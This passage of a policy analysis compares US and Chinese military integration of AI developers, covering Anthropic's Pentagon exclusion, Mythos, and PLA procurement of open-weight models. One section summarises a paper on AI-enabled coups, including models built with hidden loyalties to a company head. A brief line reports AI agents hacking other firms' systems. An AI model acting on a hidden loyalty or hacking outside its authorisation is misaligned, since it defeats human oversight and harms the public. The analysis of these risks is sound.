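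Chinese law also gives the state formal power over companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law". The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities during a mobilization, with some compensation. In response to foreign criticism, Chinese officials say the intelligence law also requires the authorities to respect people's lawful rights. The duty to cooperate is broad, though, and a company would have little chance of persuading a Chinese court to overrule the security services.

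These laws hardly matter for a model that is already public, because the PLA can download it like anyone else. They matter more for what a developer has kept private, such as an unreleased model, its customers' data or its engineers' time. The American government has some similar power, and it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But Anthropic could criticize the government openly and sue, and it won one of its two cases.

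The Chinese state can also influence developers through money and computing power. State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. A Jamestown Foundation article on the regulation of open-weight models reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. A developer that relies on the state for chips would have a strong reason to help the military even if no law required it.

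### What military association costs abroad

The US government keeps several lists of foreign companies it considers security risks. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports of American technology to listed companies, including iFlytek and Zhipu. The Pentagon has a separate list of companies that it says support China's military. In June 2026 it added Alibaba and the search and AI company Baidu, bringing the total to 188, as Stan reported in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (2026). The companies on the Pentagon's list became ineligible for American defense contracts on June 30, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026).

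Alibaba sued the Pentagon later that month to have its name removed (ABC News, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). The company says the Pentagon listed it without evidence and that its business is commercial and unconnected to the military (Dang, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*, 2026). The requests naming Qwen do not disprove this, because the PLA could run Qwen without Alibaba's help, as Airbnb does. To show that Alibaba supports the military, the government would need evidence of a contract, technical assistance or some other relationship.

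A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped Chinese military and intelligence operations and would probably keep doing so, The Jerusalem Post reported. The House Select Committee on China says DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure tied to a company that the United States lists as a Chinese military company, and that it runs on advanced Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow China to buy. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. The public tenders suggest that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models but provide little evidence that the company willingly helped, although the State Department may have secret intelligence showing that it did.

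Washington's broader argument does not require proof of a developer's intentions. If a company's models improve the PLA's abilities, American purchases and chips may strengthen a rival's armed forces. The legal duty to cooperate adds the risk that a company with no military ties today might have to help the military later. The companies can reply that this reasoning would make almost any successful Chinese technology firm a military company, and that they have no way to prove their innocence. Both arguments have some merit, but Washington's is a better reason for restricting what Americans sell to Chinese companies than for declaring that a particular company works for the military.

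These penalties may miss the companies that do most to bring the models into military use. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data were not under US sanctions. Charles Sun adds that the owner of a small firm could close it and register the same team under a new name. A contractor could therefore earn money by installing Qwen and avoid American sanctions, while Alibaba earns nothing from the project and pays lawyers to contest its listing.

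### The two countries compared

This table compares the American awards with the most common arrangement in the Chinese records, in which an integrator installs an open-weight model.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the military pay? | The developer, and often an integrator and a cloud provider as well | The integrator or hardware supplier; the developer may receive nothing |
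| Who holds the clearance? | Developers such as Anthropic, and their partners | The integrator |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes, but the government may exclude it or threaten to compel it | It cannot stop the use of a published model, and the law may require other help |
| Can the state withdraw access? | Yes, as it did with Anthropic | It can ban an integrator, but a developer without a contract has no access to lose |
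| What does the developer learn? | Potentially a good deal, through briefings and cleared engineers | Possibly nothing |
| Who gains over an equal rival? | The approved developer | The approved integrator, and probably domestic chip makers |

Much of this difference comes from how companies release their models and would exist in any country. When an American agency downloads Llama, Meta is in nearly the same position as DeepSeek. iFlytek's former subsidiary, which sells directly to the PLA, has more in common with OpenAI. Comparing the Pentagon's closed models with the PLA's open ones therefore exaggerates how much the two governments differ.

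The Chinese arrangement could change if developers stopped publishing their best models. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. If developers responded by keeping those models private, the PLA would need their cooperation to get the latest versions. Developers would then have something to offer the state and might learn much more about what the military wanted. That dependence would also make them easier for the state to pressure.

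For now, open-weight models let the PLA start work quickly. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by March a unit in Anhui Province had requested a DeepSeek-based cyber range. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months. The two periods are not directly comparable, because the Anhui unit had only published a request and still had to find a contractor and test the system. But the PLA did not have to wait for anyone to vet DeepSeek's owners and engineers, because the company did not need to take part.

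### Is China's system more unified?

American politicians often describe Chinese companies and the Chinese military as parts of one system. The Office of Senator Rick Scott, for example, writes that military-civil fusion "systematically" mobilizes companies for defense and intelligence goals, and that Chinese companies must advance the Communist Party's goals even when these conflict with US law. If this is right, the PLA can count on the cooperation of every leading Chinese developer, while the Pentagon has to persuade each American developer to work with it.

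The claim is strongest when it concerns the state's authority over developers. China's leaders have supported the same general policy for almost two decades, the law requires companies to cooperate, and the state owns part of some developers and controls resources they all need. No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly fought the PLA over how the military uses its models, the way Anthropic fought the Pentagon.

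That silence is weak evidence of agreement, however, because a dispute like Anthropic's might leave no public trace in China. A Chinese founder who objected to a military project would have good reasons to do so privately, or to accept the project and work on it slowly. The public knows a great deal about Anthropic's dispute because American companies can sue, judges publish their reasons and officials argue on social media.

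The claim is much weaker as a description of how the PLA buys AI. Its purchases are spread over at least 1,560 organizations, usually in small contracts. The published records show many separate projects but nothing as widely shared as GenAI.mil or Maven. The PLA may have such systems on classified networks, but on the public evidence, the American military has gone further in moving its personnel onto a few shared platforms.

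The PLA also has trouble supervising its suppliers. 100 Trust had permission to do classified work, and the company says Xi had reviewed its products three times, yet it submitted false documents. Sun cites a count by the think tank CSIS of more than 100 senior officers removed in recent purges, many of them over corruption in procurement. He argues that the purges help small private firms because state-owned companies relied more on relationships with the removed officers. That is plausible, but the award data do not show it. In 2023 and 2024, state-owned companies among the repeat suppliers still won more than twice as much money as nontraditional vendors.

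Chinese policy on chips has also been hard to carry out. The government wants the military to rely on domestic hardware, and the Jamestown Foundation found that contractors advertise it. But Reuters reviewed two years of patent applications from the PLA's defense technology university and seven universities with close military ties, and found 35 that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. Some of the Nvidia chips may have been bought before the United States banned their export in 2022. Nvidia says that small quantities of old chips do not enable anything new, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs. But a PLA laboratory was still asking for newer Nvidia chips in May 2025.

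The Chinese state probably has more power to force a developer to help than the American government does, but the Pentagon appears to work more closely with its leading developers day to day. A war could change this quickly, because China's mobilization law would let the state requisition data centers that developers use, and officials who now leave companies alone might start giving them orders. Peacetime purchasing records are therefore a poor guide to how unified the Chinese system would be in wartime.

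## Does integration give a developer power that an equal rival lacks?

The argument that it does has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Several developers have models good enough for the same military work.
2. Approved access to that work is scarce and slow to obtain.
3. Access yields influence, through revenue, information, a voice in policy or protection.
4. The influence lasts.
5. Therefore, developers with equal models can have unequal power.

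An approved developer obviously sells more to the military than an unapproved one. The argument that integration gives it unequal power is interesting only if the developer can also get the state to do something it would not otherwise have done.

### Whether the models are interchangeable

Rival models seem to be interchangeable for reading reports and answering questions. By September 2026, ChatGPT and Grok had taken over Claude's work in Maven. Officials had earlier feared that Claude could not easily be replaced. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that in March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, recalled the moment when defense leaders saw how indispensable Anthropic had become.

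Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, is an exception. Michael told a security conference that the Pentagon would not have Anthropic as a vendor, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO Says Anthropic Won't Be DOD Vendor*. But by mid-May the Pentagon was deploying Mythos while phasing out the company's other products, according to a Reuters report relayed in Business Today's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber model* (2026). Officials would have had little reason to do this if another developer had offered a model equally good at finding software flaws.

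Benchmark parity therefore has to be judged task by task. The premise that rivals are equal holds for work like summarizing intelligence, but it failed for cyber operations in the spring of 2026. In that case, the quality of Anthropic's model is enough to explain why the company got special treatment.

### Whether access is scarce

Anthropic waited 18 months for its facility clearance, but by May 2026 the Department had agreements with eight suppliers for its classified networks, including one that had not released a model. Mythos reached government agencies even faster. Anthropic announced it on April 7, and news reports from about mid-April, cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Department, which was still defending its designation of Anthropic as a supply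 chain risk.

A newcomer could not count on that speed. The government had already vetted Anthropic and used its models for two years, and a court order had suspended the wider ban that would have covered NASA. Access is still scarce for a developer that starts without a clearance, sponsor or partner, but officials control how scarce it is. An approved developer therefore keeps its advantage over an equal rival only until the government wants the rival's model enough to grant the rival access.

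### What access has bought

The third premise is easier to establish for revenue and information than for a voice in policy. The 2025 agreements brought the four companies some revenue and at least permitted them to gain information. The companies also agreed to comment on the Department's AI strategy, but none of the contract papers that The Intercept obtained identifies a strategy that changed because of their comments, so those clauses are so far evidence only of access.

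OpenAI's agreement for classified work is the best documented case of a developer changing what the Department required. Three days after signing it, the Department accepted tighter limits on surveillance, whereas a rival with no agreement had no terms to amend. But OpenAI had unusual advantages that week. The Department had just ordered the removal of the only language model it was known to use on classified networks, and OpenAI's own employees were among the critics of the original text. OpenAI's influence was also limited, since Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk over OpenAI's objection.

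A second case involves the defense budget, though the company, Palantir, is an integrator. Now that Maven is a long-term program, the design of a system Palantir built shapes part of that budget. No public record shows that Palantir influenced the decision to make Maven a long-term program, and commanders' support for the system may be enough to explain it.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had the largest documented effect on legislation, and his influence did not depend on a current military contract. He chaired a national commission on AI that Congress created in 2018, and Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law in 2021, according to Toh and Ayoub. Google decided to leave Project Maven, also in 2018. Schmidt's standing in the industry seems to explain his role better than anything Google was selling to the Pentagon at the time.

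Industry figures have also taken government jobs. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at the weapons maker Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025, with responsibility for its acquisition strategy. He promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and to stay out of most decisions affecting the company. Even if he keeps that promise, his views on what the Army should buy and how fast may help newer defense companies, including Anduril's competitors.

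Several rule changes that the industry wanted also benefit an approved developer and an equal rival alike. Congress has exempted nontraditional contractors from having to certify their cost and pricing data, and President Trump repealed an order that made AI companies disclose safety test results. These changes are evidence of the industry's power rather than any one developer's.

A developer can also gain influence through political donations, which require no security clearance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the President, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is more than 12 times what the Pentagon committed to OpenAI when it signed the company's first agreement that June. In the memo that leaked in March 2026, Amodei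 listed Anthropic's failure to support the President among the reasons the Department disfavored it, though he was an angry competitor at the time. Because OpenAI was a supplier and Brockman was a major donor, outsiders cannot tell which made officials more willing to listen to the company.

There is still almost no evidence that integration protects a developer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while the companies suggested ways to keep federal contracts going. The companies clearly wanted to protect their contracts, but nobody has shown that a regulator treated an approved developer more gently than an equal rival.

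The third premise is therefore true for money and probably for information. It is only partly true for policy, where the one clear success concerned a developer's own contract.

### One developer or the approved group

Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks over a serious disagreement. This refutes the fourth premise if the premise means that a single developer keeps its influence. The premise is more plausible if it is about the approved developers as a group.

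AI models can be worth a lot to a military without giving any one developer much bargaining power. Suppose a military system is worth $100 million a year with any one of three equally good models and $40 million with none. If all three developers left, the military would lose $60 million a year. If only one left, it would lose just the cost of switching, so no developer can demand much of that $60 million while the other two are willing to sell.

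Defense One (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon did not intend to rely on a single AI provider again. Having several suppliers makes each one easier to discipline. It also makes the military more dependent on frontier models overall, because offices can build more of their work around these models without worrying about losing any particular one.

The approved companies also gain when others win contracts. Saildrone, which makes uncrewed boats, and the drone company Shield AI depend on Palantir for key parts of their technology. Applied Intuition, another defense startup, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. An equally good developer that arrives later would have to persuade both the military and these companies to switch. This advantage could outlast any single contract, although the startups can change models, and a supply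 chain designation would force them to.

### What Anthropic kept after its exclusion

The strongest evidence against the whole argument is how well Anthropic did without the Department's approval. Its revenue kept growing fast, and a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's officials also had no trouble getting meetings.

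Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it announced Mythos. On April 17, ten days after the announcement, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration" on the model. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the President, was reportedly preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos. Anthropic also paid for work to secure critical software, at no cost to its national-security customers. In her August ruling, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government was still discussing Mythos with the company for use in "an array of sensitive contexts".

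Anthropic also attended an August 4 White House meeting on the government's rules for frontier models, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller developers were unhappy that the resulting rules were private.

On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Four days later, Amodei signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House, a one-page set of voluntary commitments to internal controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed.

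A company evidently did not need the Pentagon's approval to take part, and having that approval did not guarantee a place among the signatories. Anthropic and Meta signed, though neither was among the eight companies that the Department had announced for its classified networks in May. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection were among those eight but did not sign. Some of them may not have wanted to, and three of them are mainly known in this field for infrastructure.

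One explanation is that governments will listen to a developer with capable models even without integration. They have to talk to the companies whose models could cause the most trouble, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. This would also explain Meta's presence and the smaller developers' complaints.

Anthropic may also have been ahead of its rivals where it mattered, in which case its experience is weak evidence about developers with equal models. The Pentagon's treatment of Claude and Mythos supports this. Both models came from the same developer, with the same politics and quarrel with the Pentagon, yet the Pentagon removed Claude, which it could replace, and made room for Mythos, which it apparently could not. Capability protected Anthropic's access only where the company had a lead; otherwise, access depended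 on the government's decision about who could supply the military, much as the original argument predicts.

Anthropic was still partly integrated. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that the NSA was using Mythos for such operations by June 2026, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. If that is accurate, a supposedly excluded company had staff working with one of the country's most secretive military customers. Anthropic is therefore closer to a developer that lost most of its military business but kept the part the government valued most than to one with no integration.

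Getting a hearing also gives a developer less power than it may seem to. By the end of September, Anthropic had neither got the Pentagon's designation lifted nor got its two limits back into a Pentagon contract. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate for slowing frontier development, called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, treated it as a success in its own right. The Accord's terms, which leave room for laws later but rely on companies to police themselves for now, were closer to what Sacks wanted than to what Amodei wanted.

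### Whether the state gains more than the developer

On the opposite view, integration mainly gives the state power over developers. Anthropic dropped most of its usage restrictions at the Department's request, and OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes". The Department also asked OpenAI for models that would rarely refuse. A developer without military customers would not have faced these requests.

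Officials also objected to how Anthropic trained its models. Michael said on television that the Pentagon could not accept a supplier's "different policy preference" being "baked into the model", according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. A developer that wants to keep such a customer has a reason to train its models to fit the customer's preferences. If it trains its civilian models the same way, those preferences could reach people who have nothing to do with the military.

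The government had milder options than the designation. The University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026) points out that it could have ended the contract or invited new bids, and that it chose the designation while it was completing its agreement with OpenAI. The piece interprets this choice as an attempt to change the terms on which frontier developers deal with the government. OpenAI, Google and xAI could all see the consequences of refusing.

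Much of the state's power over developers does not come from integration, though. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the White House restricted Mythos 5 in June 2026 and that parts of the NSA lost access to it. The government had already expelled the company from most military work. The restriction also hurt one of the government's own intelligence agencies, a reminder that "the state" in this debate is several organizations that can want different things.

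The government has also sought early access to new models through a confidential, voluntary process for frontier developers in general. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish the framework. A developer without a defense contract could still feel pressure to take part.

Integration adds to the government's power over a developer by giving the government more to take away. How much that matters depends on which side could better withstand a separation. In February 2026 Anthropic could afford to lose a contract that was tiny compared with its revenue, and the Department could tolerate several months of disruption. The Department would not give up its clause and Anthropic would not give up its limits, so their business relationship ended. Neither had influence, in the strict sense, over the other on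 the point they cared about most.

The view that integration instead gives the government power over developers is most convincing for small developers with replaceable models, which could not realistically refuse the government. It is least convincing for a large developer that has something the government cannot get elsewhere. Between those extremes, the government usually has more bargaining power when developers' models score about equally on benchmarks, because it can choose among developers more easily than they can choose among governments.

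### Concentration of power and the case for several suppliers

Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, are concerned more with how few companies share the gains than with which developer wins. They found that much of the military's AI spending so far had gone to a handful of technology firms, and that industry leaders also help shape the rules for buying, testing and overseeing that technology. They think the move to AI may replace the old defense industry's concentration with a new one. They argue that companies promote AI as the difference between winning and losing wars, and that this has encouraged the Pentagon to take shortcuts in testing.

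The new firms are still much smaller than the old ones. Lockheed Martin had $76 billion in defense revenue in fiscal 2025, about 84 times Palantir's $903 million, which was less than 0.1% of a trillion-dollar defense budget. But Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, or about $4.90 for every $1,000 of defense revenue, compared with about 15 cents for Lockheed. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Palantir also lobbies on civilian business, but it still suggests that Palantir is investing in political influence well ahead of its present sales.

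*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use very advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems that obey only him would no longer need their cooperation. The head of an AI company could also build models with a hidden loyalty to himself and sell them to the military. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion and planning.

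Part of their remedy is for developers to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, and for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's model has a hidden loyalty, models from other companies might detect it or refuse to cooperate with it. The Pentagon's policy of buying from several developers fits this advice, although officials adopted it to avoid depending on one company.

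Having several suppliers offers much less protection against a government leader who misuses AI. If the Department can drop any developer whose model refuses an order, competition may leave it with only models that obey, and having eight suppliers helps little when all eight accept the same terms. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and more oversight of government use, which matter more here than the number of companies. Independence is also hard to achieve when several developers reach users through the same integrator's software.

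Supporters of the Department reply that an elected government should command its own military tools. A developer's veto is also concentrated power, and voters have even less control over it. The appeals court described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly restricted model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

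This is a good argument against letting a company approve individual operations, but a weaker one for removing every limit a developer might set in advance, since the government can always buy from someone else. It also matters who speaks for the elected government. Hegseth introduced the "any lawful use" clause in a memorandum, and Congress has not voted on it. Thayer, who sided with the Department, agreed with Judge Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review.

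If Congress set clear rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, developers would have less reason to write their own, and a Secretary could not relax Congress's rules alone. The Department would keep command within the law, and Anthropic's concern that surveillance law has not kept up with AI would go to Congress, which can change that law. But Congress may act slowly or not at all, and the Department and the developers have to sign contracts in the meantime.

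### The four test cases decided

A cleared developer has an advantage over a rival without clearance, even if their models are equally good. It can sell to customers that the rival cannot reach, may learn what the military will want next, and can bargain over the terms of its own contract. The conclusion of the five-step argument is therefore correct in a modest form. But these are mostly opportunities, and there is little evidence that they let a developer change wider government policy. The advantage shrinks when the government approves the rival, and disappears if the government excludes the cleared developer.

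An open-weight developer gains no influence from military use alone, because it cannot set terms or threaten to leave. Meta has influence in Washington, but its enormous commercial businesses and plans for its own political committee explain that influence better than military use of Llama does. This conclusion would change if the military came to need the developer's help with later versions, or if the developer stopped publishing its best models.

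A sole supplier whose access the state can cancel has bargaining power for about as long as the state would need to replace it. For Claude that was roughly seven months, and Anthropic could not use that power to get the contract terms it wanted. A sole supplier with a capability nobody else has is in a stronger position, as Mythos showed, but that strength comes from the model rather than from integration. Having the only approved model is therefore valuable but gives a company little influence. To keep that position, the company will usually have to avoid the disagreements in which influence would matter.

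Palantir, the integrator, has the most secure advantage of the four, even though it has no frontier model. The Department changed the models inside Maven and kept Maven, and an equally good model would not give a competitor Palantir's data connections or its trained users. Palantir is still a supplier that follows orders, as it did when it had to remove Claude. It probably has more influence over what the military buys than any single developer does, but nobody has yet tested whether it could refuse the Department something important and keep its role.
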